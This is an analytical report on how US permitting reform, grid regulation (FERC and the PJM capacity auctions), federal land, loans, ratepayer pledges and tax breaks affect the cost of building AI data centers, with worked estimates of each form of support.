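A company that has turbines still needs a permit to run them. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the operator applied on January 11, 2025 to run ten gas turbines, and the state's environmental agency issued the permit 11 days later.

### Which permits are federal

As is typical, a state agency issued that Texas permit. The Clean Air Act is a federal law, but states carry out most of the permitting under it. Ungovr's *United States*, an unofficial legal reference page, explains that most data centers' backup generators count as minor sources of pollution and go through state or district permitting programs. A very large fleet can count as a major source, and its owner then has to install the best available pollution controls and show that the emissions won't push local air pollution past federal limits. A site that runs on turbines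 all day is more likely to reach that threshold than one that keeps generators for emergencies.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) also requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. Private construction isn't itself a federal action, so it falls under NEPA only if it needs a federal permit, money or land. According to Ungovr, most private projects on private land never fall under it.

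The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Data centers mostly fall under state and local siting rules, and no federal permit applies to all of them. Their power supply is more likely to need a federal permit. Of the 19 data center energy projects the report lists as examples, at least six are nuclear plants, hydroelectric plants or interstate gas pipelines, which federal agencies license directly. Most of the others are gas turbines, solar farms and similar projects, which might need a federal permit if they crossed a wetland or federal land. The 19 are not a random sample, but they suggest that federal licensing is common enough to matter for some kinds of power and is irrelevant to many sites.

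The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14318* (2025), signed in July of that year, aims at the federal part. A project qualifies if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million or if it adds more than 100 MW of electricity demand. Officials can also designate projects that meet neither test. For qualifying projects, President Trump told agencies to:

- find or create categorical exclusions, which exempt routine kinds of action from full NEPA review;
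- presume that federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA;
- publish schedules for expedited reviews on a federal dashboard;
- consider a nationwide permit for building in wetlands and waterways;
- revise rules under the clean air, clean water and toxic substances laws where those rules affect data centers.

The order also covers power lines, pipelines, turbines and chip plants that serve data centers, which may prove to be its more useful part. The order can't override a county that refuses to rezone farmland or a state that takes two years to decide on an air permit.

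How much time the federal fast track saves is uncertain. Compute Law Blog, an anonymous site and a weak source, puts the saving at roughly 18 months of review. *Shifts in NEPA Affecting Data Center Development*, by the environmental law firm Beveridge & Diamond, describes a leaner NEPA process after a Supreme Court ruling and the repeal of older regulations, but warns that lawsuits over the new rules could cause delays.

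Even if the 18-month saving is right, a project benefits only when federal review is the last thing it is waiting for. If that were true of one project in ten, the average saving across all projects would be 1.8 months, worth at most about 1.3% of the annualized cost. One in ten is a guess, and the actual share would have to be several times higher for federal permitting reform to be worth about as much as a faster grid connection.

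### FERC's orders to the grid operators

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has more influence over the wait for power because it regulates the high-voltage grid in most of the country, though the main Texas grid is largely outside its authority. On June 18, 2026, FERC told the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their rules for large customers within 60 days or propose new ones. In its order to PJM, whose territory includes Northern Virginia, FERC (2026) suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site.

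FERC asked for quicker studies of requests to join the grid and clearer rules for data centers built beside power plants. It also wanted new kinds of service for customers that can cut their demand when the grid is strained, faster studies of power plants built to serve nearby data centers, and protection against cost shifting. Gulstone, Forshay and colleagues (2026) point out in *FERC Advances New Oversight Framework for Large Loads and Co-Located Generation* that FERC chose six regional proceedings over one national rule and claimed no new authority over retail customers. States still decide where power plants go and what local utilities charge.

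The grid operators could ask for a pause of up to 90 days, according to NASUCA (2026), the association of state consumer advocates. A pause moved the deadline from August to November. Howland (2026) reports that major operators filed their proposals on November 16, in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

PJM's proposal includes the clearest claim about time saved. *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026), from the operator's own publication, PJM Inside Lines, describes a single study of new power plants and large customers that would take one year instead of two. Applicants would have to put up money and show that they are ready to build earlier than they do now, which should remove speculative requests. There is some reason to expect this to work, because industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that about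 two-thirds of data center power requests disappear when developers have to pay.

If cutting a year from the study let data centers open a full year sooner, it would be worth up to $543 million for each 100 MW. The value could be lower because the study is only the first step in getting connected. New American power projects above 20 MW had a median wait of 30 months for approval in 2024, then another 35 months before they began operating. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive on average, and some take five. If a site needs a transformer that can't be ordered until the study is done, finishing the study a year sooner shortens the wait by a year. If the utility has already ordered the transformer, the site may still have to wait for it after the study ends, so a shorter study may save less time.

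Customers also disagree about whether PJM's plan would be faster. Writing for an association of corporate energy buyers, Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the combined queue would slow down both new power plants and new customers. Earlier reforms don't settle the question. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform* that grid operators had made significant progress in changing their rules for power plants by June 2026, but that the trade group Advanced Energy United had no evidence yet that they were processing requests more quickly.

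FERC may also reject PJM's new proposal. In October 2026 it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan, which would have cut power to large customers that hadn't brought matching new generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, by Howland (2026), reports that the commission found the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory. PJM has asked for a decision on the new proposal within 120 days, which would be in March 2027. Data centers in its region have gained nothing from the proposal so far.

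An estimate made now should therefore multiply the value by a probability. If the plan has a 50% chance of taking effect and working, and equipment shortages cancel six months of the year it would save, the expected value is half of the $353 million for a six-month delay, or about $177 million per 100 MW. Using the electricity conversion, that is just under 3% of the annualized cost.

The new services for flexible customers could save more time than quicker studies, because a site could connect before the utility has finished reinforcing the grid. In return, the site would use less power when demand on the grid is highest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that the United States and the European Union could connect about 110 GW of new data centers if those sites cut their demand just 1% of the time. For a 100 MW site with initial revenue of $2.4 billion a year, losing 1%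 of its hours would cost about $24 million a year, roughly as much as a two-week delay, though batteries could avoid some of that loss. Training runs suit this arrangement better than services with waiting customers, because a run can save its progress and pause, although hundreds of thousands of expensive chips then stand idle until it restarts.

### Federal land

The executive order also told the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to open federal land to data centers. That month the Energy Department chose four of its sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In July 2026 it selected Amentum, an engineering and nuclear services company, for Savannah River. Plans for a $100 billion campus at Paducah were announced the same month. By September 2026 developers had proposed data centers on at least 17,600 acres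 of public land in the West.

Free land would save the company very little, as with any data center. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use an average price of $244,000 an acre for data center land and allow up to 250 acres for a 100 MW site, or up to $61 million. That is about what the company loses in four to six weeks of delay at the Carnegie prices. Even at the $10 million a month for an empty building, a six-month delay would cost about as much as the land.

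Land is also a small part of the cost of the largest projects. If the Paducah campus covered 2,000 acres at the average price, the land would be worth $488 million, or half a percent of the $100 billion. At the same price, the 17,600 acres in the West would be worth $4.3 billion. They could hold about 7 GW of data centers, which would cost some $60 billion a year to own and run, while a 9% return on the land would be less than $0.4 billion a year. The land is probably worth much less than these estimates, because land is cheaper in large parcels and away from established data center markets.

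Electricity is a bigger expense than land, and federal policy is that companies should pay for it. Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026) reports that the big technology companies have promised to pay for grid upgrades and to build power plants for their new sites, while the Energy Department develops campuses with streamlined permits. On those terms, a company with a free lease would still pay nearly all of its costs.

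Any large benefit must therefore come from saving time, but using federal land can either speed up or slow down a project. The Paducah site used enormous amounts of electricity to enrich uranium for decades, so heavy power lines already run to it. That may save a company years of transmission work, though it still has to find power generation. Federal land also has a single owner that wants the project. AGC's *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, from the construction industry's trade association, describes how local reviews on private land can involve zoning decisions, site approvals and public hearings, and many local governments are reconsidering their rules as opposition grows.

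The value of avoiding a refusal depends on what the company would do next. If a county has a one in four chance of rejecting a project after nine months of work, and the company would then have to start again, the expected loss is a little over two months. At the Carnegie prices, that time is worth $100 million to $133 million for 100 MW, about twice the price of the land. But a developer with permits pending in three counties may lose no time when one of them refuses, and the big cloud companies usually have other sites available.

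A federal lease can trigger the environmental review that most private projects avoid, because leasing the land is a federal action and NEPA applies unless an exclusion covers it. Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026) write in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* that the government may also keep ownership and inspection rights, and that projects often have to follow federal property, environmental and security rules during construction and operation.

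Choosing a developer also takes time. At Savannah River, a year passed between the choice of the site and the selection of Amentum. OpenAI energized the first phase of its Abilene site in 13 months, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Time to power is measured from approval, so it wouldn't include the year at Savannah River, and no finished buildings worth billions of dollars sat idle during that year. But a company that needed computing soon would have had little reason to wait for the site.

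An estimate for a federal site also has to avoid counting the benefit of opening sooner twice. Land with access to power sells for much more than other land because buyers are paying to open sooner. If a department leases a plot next to a large substation for the price of ordinary farmland, the difference in rent and the months saved measure the same benefit, so only one belongs in the total. The Trump administration told the Defense Department to lease its land competitively. If enough companies bid, the winning rent will include most of the value of opening sooner, and the department will receive that money instead of the company keeping it.

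## Pricing American electricity and grid spending

An American data center's electricity price has four main parts. The energy charge pays for each kilowatt-hour that power plants generate. The capacity charge pays plants to be available at the busiest hours, whether or not they run. The transmission charge pays for high-voltage lines, and the local network charge pays for the smaller lines and substations that reach most customers. In much of the country, one utility provides all four services at a regulated rate. Elsewhere, suppliers buy energy and capacity in markets run by a grid operator.

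PJM runs the largest of these markets, covering 13 states and Washington, D.C. An independent company, Monitoring Analytics, watches over it. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) puts the average wholesale cost of power in 2025 at 8.27 cents per kilowatt-hour:

| Part | Cents per kilowatt-hour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 4.9 | 60% |
| Transmission | 1.9 | 22% |
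| Capacity | 1.3 | 16% |
| Other | 0.2 | 2% |

The local network costs extra, but a gigawatt site usually connects directly to high-voltage lines and uses little of the local network. Capacity cost 1.96 cents in the first half of 2026, up from 0.64 cents a year earlier, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge* (2026).

### Where other customers can end up paying

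Utilities usually spread the cost of transmission lines over all their customers, in proportion to how much power each uses at the busiest hours. If a utility builds lines that only a new campus needs, at a cost of $100 million a year, and the campus accounts for a tenth of peak demand, the campus pays $10 million a year and everyone else pays $90 million. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated that utilities in seven PJM states passed on more than $4 billion of data center connection costs this way in 2024. Customers will repay the $4 billion over decades, so the yearly cost is perhaps a tenth of that.

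A *special contract* sets a price that a utility negotiates with one large customer, often in secret. If the price is below cost, the regulator may let the utility recover the difference from its other customers at the next rate increase. A price that was fair at first can fall below cost if the contract fixes it for 20 years and new power plants become more expensive.

Other customers may also have to pay for *unused plant*. Suppose a utility spends $2 billion on plant and lines for a data center and recovers the money in equal amounts over 30 years. If the data center closes after ten years, the utility still has $1.33 billion to recover. The loss is smaller if another customer wants the power.

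The last route is the *capacity auction*, where demand from data centers can raise the price for everyone. It involves the largest sums and the most disagreement over whether they count as a subsidy.

### Estimating the shifted sum

The sum shifted to other customers is the cost of serving the data center minus what the data center pays. It takes four steps to estimate:

1. Add up what the utility spends only because the data center is there, including fuel, new plant, lines and substations. Convert the capital to a yearly cost with a capital recovery factor.
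2. Decide whether the data center should also pay a share of the existing network. If it pays only the cost it adds, other customers are no worse off, but they get no help with the old lines it uses.
3. Add the expected loss if the site closes early, which is the chance of closure times the unpaid cost of whatever nobody else can use.
4. Subtract everything the data center pays, including upfront payments for lines and any minimum charges.

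Outsiders can rarely complete the first step, because a new line often serves several purposes and the utility decides how to describe it. The second step requires a judgment about what is fair, so two estimates made in good faith can differ by tens of millions of dollars a year.

### The PJM auctions

PJM forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve and holds an auction to pay power plants for committing to be available. Every plant it chooses earns the same price. That price was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 and $269.92 for the next. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) puts the price in the July 2026 auction at $325, the maximum the rules allowed, and the total cost at $16.4 billion. PJM bought 99% of the capacity on offer and still fell 6.8 GW short of its target.

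Monitoring Analytics estimates the effect of data centers by calculating what the auction would have cost without them. The difference was $6.3 billion, or 38% of the total, for July's auction, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). It was $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion for the last four auctions. Utility Dive (2026) reports that this added 1.05 cents to the average wholesale cost of a kilowatt-hour from January through July 2026. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $105 more if its supplier passed on the whole increase.

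Many of these data centers don't exist yet. In January 2026 the monitor found that forecasts of future sites had raised capacity prices by 61%, while existing and committed sites had raised them by only 4%, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026). In its headline, the association attributes $47 billion of costs over three years to unbuilt sites. However, that is roughly the total cost of three auctions, and the monitor attributes $23.1 billion of it to data centers of all kinds.

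The forecasts were probably much too high. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's electricity customers, objected that utilities were expecting 32 GW of new data center demand by 2028. At the office's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, developers would have to spend nearly $1 trillion in PJM's territory alone. Utilities have since lowered their forecasts. PJM had planned a special purchase of 6,800 MW to cover its shortfall, but may now need as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). In November the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

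Some analysts blame PJM more than data centers. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) rebuilds the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimates that the model's errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, calls data centers the main driver of the shortage but finds that permits, scarce equipment and one-year price commitments have kept developers from building new plants.

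These explanations can all be right, but the dollar amounts they assign to each cause can't be added together. Suppose a region has 8 GW of spare capacity, then data centers add 6 GW of demand and 6 GW of old plants close. Either change alone would leave enough capacity, but together they cause a shortage. An analyst who removes the data centers from the model will attribute the whole price rise to them, and one who keeps the old plants open will attribute the same rise to the closures.

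### When a higher price is a subsidy

The $6.3 billion is a real cost to those who pay it, but it doesn't measure a subsidy to data centers, because data centers pay the higher price too. In a hypothetical market, 100 GW of ordinary customers pay $200 per megawatt per day for capacity. Data centers add 10 GW, and the price rises to $300. The total bill rises by $4.7 billion a year, all of which goes to power plant owners. The monitor's method would attribute that whole increase to data centers. They pay $1.1 billion of it themselves, and the other customers pay the remaining $3.6 billion.

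High capacity prices therefore hurt data centers. At $325 per megawatt-day, a gigawatt of capacity costs $119 million a year, compared with $11 million at the 2024 price. The July auction brought in only 525 MW of new plants and upgrades. Most of the money went to existing plants, so little of it counts as cost shifting.

Data centers get a discount if the auction price is below the cost of new supply. For July's auction, PJM extended a price limit it had agreed on with Pennsylvania's governor for the previous two auctions. PJM estimates that without the limit, the price would have been about $555 in most of the region and the total $29.7 billion. The $230 difference is worth $84 million a year for each gigawatt of capacity, or 1% of the annualized cost of Epoch AI's site. That is closer to an upper bound on the discount than a best guess, because prices in a shortage can rise well above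 the cost of a new plant, and PJM doesn't know how sellers would have bid without the limit. The limit also lowers the price for every household and factory in the region, so it probably wouldn't meet the WTO's requirement that a subsidy be specific to certain industries.

Monitoring Analytics would still call the current arrangement a massive transfer of wealth. It argues that regulators make a choice when they connect a data center to a system that can't supply it, and that other customers shouldn't be "treated as a free source of insurance for data centers." This argument has some merit, because PJM's reserve has fallen to 14.4%, against a target of 20%. Other customers now face higher bills and a higher risk of blackouts, and none of the dollar figures include that risk.

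### The Dallas Fed simulation

*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, examines energy prices instead of capacity. It uses the running costs of more than 3,000 coal, gas and oil units across the country. For every hour from 2021 to September 2025, its model sets each region's price as a grid operator would, from the cost of the last unit needed. The researchers then run the model again without the data centers' demand.

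Nobody publishes how much power each data center uses, so Kay and colleagues tried four assumptions, the highest being that every site runs at full power all the time. They found that data centers had raised wholesale energy prices by 2 to 6% on average. In the region that includes Virginia and the Carolinas, the increase was about half a cent per kilowatt-hour, or more than 10%. Although Texas has the second most data centers, the increase there was less than a tenth of a cent, probably because developers have built so many new power plants in the state.

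In one of the two middle cases, buyers paid $34.4 billion more over the whole period because of data centers. Of this, $21.8 billion covered the cost of generating the extra power, and the other $12.6 billion was added income for generators. Only $5.6 billion of that income came from competitive markets, where the owners can keep it. The rest came from areas with regulated utilities, where Kay and colleagues expect customers to get it back eventually. Data centers are also buyers, so even the $5.6 billion overstates what other customers lost.

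The simulation measures a short-run effect because it keeps the same power plants and flows between regions with or without the data centers. It also leaves out capacity and transmission charges. For 2028, Kay and colleagues project price increases of about 20% if developers build a moderate share of the planned sites and 50% if developers build everything and run it constantly, which the researchers consider very unlikely.

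### When new customers lower rates

A new customer can also make power cheaper for everyone else. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours, so its fixed cost is 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 7 billion. If the utility doesn't have to build anything, the fixed cost falls to 3.7 cents. If it has to spend another $350 million a year on plant and lines, the fixed cost stays at 5 cents, and if it has to spend more, everyone's rates go up.

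Some evidence suggests that this happened in recent years. In *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices*, Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, compared American states from 2019 to 2024. Prices after inflation generally fell in the states where electricity use grew fastest and rose where it shrank. Low prices may explain part of the growth in use, since large users look for states with cheap power.

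In 2024 the Virginia legislature's audit commission, JLARC, found that data centers were paying their share of costs under existing rates, but it expected that building for further growth would raise other customers' bills.

The studies disagree less than they seem to because they measure different things. Wiser and colleagues studied whole retail bills over years when many grids had spare capacity. The PJM monitor studies one charge in one region after the spare capacity had run out. Kay and colleagues use actual demand across the whole country but cover only the energy part of the bill. People who expect lower rates argue that the shortage is temporary and that high prices will bring new plants. The monitor replies that four high-priced auctions have brought very few. The monitor has the better argument for a gigawatt site that opens in PJM in 2027. In a region with idle plants and lines,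 the amount shifted to other customers could well be negative, in which case it should be counted as zero support.

### Federal loans and guarantees

The Department of Energy lends money for power plants and lines at lower rates than private lenders charge, or guarantees private loans so that lenders charge less. In November 2025 it lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had agreed in 2024 to buy the reactor's power for 20 years.

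Constellation has to repay the $1 billion government loan, so the subsidy is the interest it saves compared with a private loan carrying the same risk. Assuming a private rate of 7% and a government rate of 5%, repaying $1 billion over 20 years would cost $94 million a year privately and $80 million through the government, a saving of $14 million a year. If the reactor runs 90% of the time, that is about 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, or less than 0.2% of the annualized cost of a 1 GW AI site. Taxpayers lose money only if Constellation defaults, but they carry that risk for 20 years, and a private lender would have charged for it.

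Microsoft may not have gained anything from the loan. It agreed on a price more than a year earlier, so Constellation keeps the saving unless the contract lowers the price when financing is cheaper.

Other federal loans are larger but benefit many more customers. In October 2025 the department guaranteed $1.6 billion of borrowing by the utility AEP to rebuild about 5,000 miles of power lines in five states. AEP expected to save $275 million in interest, or about $9 million a year over 30 years. In February 2026 the department announced $26.5 billion in loans to Southern Company's utilities in Georgia and Alabama, and expected them to save customers more than $7 billion, or around $230 million a year over 30 years. Data centers are one reason these utilities are building so much, but they would receive only a share of the saving, and only if regulators passed it on in rates. None of these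 loans is likely to cut the cost of an AI site by as much as half a percent.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, seven companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. The American Public Power Association lists them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. They promised to build, bring or buy enough new generation for their data centers, to pay for all the grid upgrades the sites need, and to pay for this power and equipment whether or not they use it. Keeping these promises in full would end nearly all cost shifting by new sites.

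The Pledge doesn't bind the companies. President Trump's proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), declares it national policy but contains no deadline, penalty or way to measure compliance. The companies are to negotiate new rates voluntarily with utilities and states, and their promises become enforceable only when they sign a contract or a regulator approves a rate.

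In PJM, companies may not be able to keep the Pledge even if they want to. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that keeping it is impossible under current rules and that the only solution is a separate auction for data centers. As long as everyone buys capacity in one auction, demand from data centers affects what everyone pays.

Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026) proposes that PJM remove forecast data centers from its next two regular auctions. Each new data center would have to sign a 15-year contract with a new power plant in its own part of the grid, either directly or through a separate auction. The plant's output would have to match the data center's demand hour by hour, so a solar farm would need batteries. A data center without a contract could have its power cut when supplies are short. If either side failed,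 the other would bear the loss and ordinary customers would owe nothing.

PJM chose a different design, which the monitor says leaves the final risk with other customers. In September FERC approved only part of it, because of concerns about who would pay (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). PJM filed a new version on October 29 and plans to open bidding on March 1, 2027 (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026, *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart*). Even a good federal design would need help from the states, which control retail rates. PJM said in its first filing that the plan's success depended on states preventing cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

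### State tariffs for large users

A tariff is a utility's published set of prices and terms, and once the state regulator approves it, it binds customers who take service under it. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved one for AEP Ohio that applies to new data centers larger than 25 MW. For up to 12 years, they have to pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less. Virginia's regulator approved a similar tariff for Dominion Energy in November 2025, to start in 2027. Large users there have to sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and local network capacity they reserve, and at least 60% of the generation capacity.

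These terms discourage speculation. After Ohio's decision, requests from data centers in AEP Ohio's territory fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Other customers should pay less for capacity because forecasts include fewer data centers that will never be built, and this may be the tariffs' biggest benefit.

The tariffs protect less well against unused infrastructure. If a utility recovers its spending over 30 years, it still has 60% left to recover when a 12-year contract ends and 53% when a 14-year contract ends. AEP Ohio delivers power but doesn't generate it, so its minimum charge doesn't cover the cost of power plants.

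A minimum charge also does not correct a price that is too low. If new power costs 9 cents and the rate is 7, a customer that has to pay for 85% of its reserved power still pays 7 cents. But Dominion's tariff puts large users in a separate rate class, which makes it easier for the regulator to charge them for the new plants they require. How much cost shifting the tariff prevents will depend on the rates the regulator sets for that class.

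### A two-cent underpayment

Suppose a utility on a grid with no spare capacity has to build $3.5 billion of plant and lines for Epoch AI's 1 GW site, which uses 7.09 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Suppose also that the site pays nothing upfront. All the utility's figures are invented.

| Item | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Fuel and running costs, at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour | $284 million |
| New plant and lines, $3.5 billion × 0.09 | $315 million |
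| Expected loss from early closure | $10 million |
| Cost of service | $609 million |
| Paid by the data center, at 6.6 cents | $468 million |
| Shifted to other customers | $141 million |

The factor of 0.09 reflects a return of about 8% over 30 years. The expected loss assumes a one in five chance that the site closes after ten years, when two-thirds of the $3.5 billion is still outstanding and other customers can use only half of that. This gives a loss of $233 million in year ten, or about $10 million a year after discounting.

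The data center underpays by 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $141 million a year. That is 1.7% of the $8.5 billion annualized cost, or 1.6% of what the site would cost without the support. If the site ran at a full gigawatt every hour of the year, the underpayment would be $175 million, or 2.1%. Spread over two million other customers, $141 million is about $70 each per year, which can anger a lot of voters even though the subsidy hardly affects the cost of a training run.

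The Pledge would remove the whole $141 million if the company kept it. A 14-year minimum charge would remove only part of the $10 million for early closure. To recover the rest, the regulator would have to raise the site's rate from 6.6 to about 8.6 cents.

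## Pricing American tax breaks

Data centers in the United States get three main tax breaks. Most states exempt their equipment from sales tax, many local governments reduce their property tax, and the federal government lets companies deduct the full price of equipment in the year they buy it. The examples here assume a 1 GW site with $30 billion of servers and networking equipment and an annualized cost of about $9.9 billion, as Epoch AI estimated in November 2025. Epoch AI's newer model has $24 billion of equipment, which would make each break on equipment worth a fifth less but keep its share of the total cost about the same.

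### Sales tax

At a rate of 6%, the company would owe $1.8 billion in sales tax on $30 billion of equipment. Multiplying this by the capital recovery factor of 0.24 gives $0.43 billion a year. The exemption therefore equals almost three-quarters of the site's electricity bill and about 4% of the unsupported cost.

If the company bought a new set of chips every four years at the same price, it would pay $5.4 billion in sales tax over twelve years. The yearly figure already accounts for these repeat purchases.

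Many exemptions cover more than computers. *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025), a study for the subsidy-tracking group Good Jobs First, lists building materials, chillers, batteries and backup generators among the items usually exempted. Texas also exempts electricity. If half of the $14 billion spent on buildings and power equipment would otherwise be taxable, exempting it saves another $55 million a year, and exempting the electricity saves $35 million. The full package is then worth about $0.52 billion a year, or 5% of the unsupported cost.

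Estimates that compare the tax with profit produce much larger percentages. In *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, a paper for the National Taxpayers Union, Walczak (2026) describes a $1 billion data center that earns $33 million a year. It would pay $58.3 million in sales tax in its first year and an average of $9.7 million a year after that, or 29% of its profit. Over ten years, its federal, state and local taxes together could reach 88.6% of profit. But this site has thin margins. It takes in 22 cents a year for each dollar invested, while the AI site in the Carnegie model starts at more than 50 cents. The same sales tax would take a much smaller share of that site's profit.

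### Property tax

Local governments charge property tax every year on the assessed value of land and buildings, and some also tax the equipment inside. An abatement reduces the bill for a fixed number of years.

Suppose a county assesses a site's buildings and power equipment at $10 billion and taxes them at 1%, or $100 million a year. If the county waives 75% of the tax for ten years, the company saves $75 million a year over that period. At a 9% return, those savings are worth $481 million on the day the site opens. Multiplying by the factor of 0.13 for buildings spreads that value over the life of the site, giving $63 million a year, or 0.6% of the site's cost.

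The abatement can be worth much more if the county also taxes servers. If their assessed value averages half of the $30 billion purchase price as they age and the company replaces them, the agreement saves another $94 million a year, for a total of $157 million, or about 1.5% of the cost.

LeRoy and Tarczynska report that Apple won $208 million in state and local subsidies for a data center in Waukee, Iowa. The value of that package depends on when the money arrives. If Apple received it in equal amounts over 20 years, or $10.4 million a year, the package would be worth about $95 million at the start, less than half the reported total. The $208 million also combines state and local support, so an analyst who added a separate estimate of Apple's sales tax savings might count the same money twice.

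Property tax breaks are hard to study nationally. Eight of the state programs that LeRoy and Tarczynska examined include property tax abatements, but only three of those states publish any figures on the revenue lost. Iowa's local governments gave up $23 million in property tax in 2020, about 15% of the $151 million total for sales and property tax breaks that year. Data centers can also be a major source of local revenue. In Loudoun County, Virginia, they provide almost 45% of county revenue from 3% of the land, according to Walczak.

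### Immediate write-off

Companies pay federal income tax at 21% of their profit. A company that buys equipment ordinarily deducts the price over several years. Under the immediate write-off, also called bonus depreciation, it deducts the whole price at once. Congress made this permanent in 2025.

The company doesn't deduct any more in total. It pays less tax now and more later, so its gain is the return it can earn on the money in the meantime:

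Gain = tax rate × (1 − present value of the normal deductions per dollar of equipment)

For $100 of computer equipment, the normal deductions and their values at a 9% discount rate are:

| Tax year | Normal deduction | Value at purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 2 | $32.00 | $29.36 |
| 3 | $19.20 | $16.16 |
| 4 | $11.52 | $8.90 |
| 5 | $11.52 | $8.16 |
| 6 | $5.76 | $3.74 |
| Total | $100.00 | $86.32 |

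Deducting $100 immediately is worth $13.68 more than deducting it on this schedule. At a 21% tax rate, the company gains $2.87, or about 3% of the price. On $30 billion of equipment, the gain is $860 million, or $210 million a year.

Comparing this figure with the others requires converting it to a pre-tax amount. A company can deduct ordinary costs, so a dollar spent on electricity costs it only 79 cents after tax. A dollar off its income tax bill saves it the full dollar, as much as it would save by cutting ordinary costs by $1.27. The write-off is therefore worth as much as a cut in ordinary costs of about $0.26 billion a year.

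A company gets the full gain at once only if it has enough taxable profit to deduct the equipment from. Large cloud companies usually do, but a developer that is losing money may have to carry the deduction forward for years and lose much of the advantage.

The three breaks together are worth almost 8% of what this site would cost without them:

| Break | Value at the start | Value per year | Share of unsupported cost |
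|---|---|---|---|
| Sales tax exemption on equipment | $1.8 billion | $0.43 billion | 4% |
| Immediate write-off | $0.86 billion | $0.26 billion | 2.4% |
| Property tax abatement (invented terms) | $1.2 billion | $0.16 billion | 1.5% |

### Comparison with the Carnegie model

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also priced tax breaks for their 100 MW American site. Losing typical state incentives would reduce the site's life-cycle value by $338 million, and losing the immediate write-off would reduce it by $61 million.

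A sales tax break alone could explain nearly all of the first figure, $338 million, though typical state incentives may include other breaks. A 6% tax on $3 billion of equipment, a tenth of the amount for 1 GW, is $180 million. With new chips every four years, the company would pay the tax three times at the Carnegie site. If every set of equipment cost the same, the three payments would have a present value of $436 million at the model's 6% discount rate. Deducting the sales tax from taxable income would reduce the company's cost to $344 million.

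Carnegie's figure for the write-off is harder to reproduce. At a 6% discount rate, waiting for deductions is less costly, so the gain falls from 3% of the equipment price to 2%. That is $61 million on $3 billion of equipment, which matches Carnegie's figure exactly but covers only the first set of chips. Three sets at the same price would raise the gain to almost $150 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues may have assumed cheaper replacements or faster normal deductions, in which case the exact match is a coincidence.

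State incentives are worth more in both calculations because a state that exempts equipment from sales tax never collects that money, while the federal write-off mostly delays tax payments by a few years.

The two estimates agree more closely on the total than on the individual tax breaks. Converted using the electricity price, the Carnegie losses equal 5.4% of annualized cost for state incentives and 1% for the write-off, or a little over 6% together. The direct calculation gives about 6.5% for the sales tax exemption and write-off combined.

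### What states give up

State budgets show how quickly these exemptions have grown. The figures in this table come from Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking* and from LeRoy and Tarczynska:

| State | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | about $100 million a year (forecast) | $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025 |
| Texas | $130 million for fiscal 2025 (forecast) | over $1 billion in fiscal 2025 |
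| Georgia | $10 million in 2020 | $625 million in 2026 |
| Illinois | $10 million in 2020 | $370 million in 2023 |

The Texas comptroller made the $130 million forecast in February 2023 and raised it to $1 billion less than two years later. *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026) reports that the state now expects to give up $3.2 billion over two years. Three years earlier, it forecast about $180 million for the same period.

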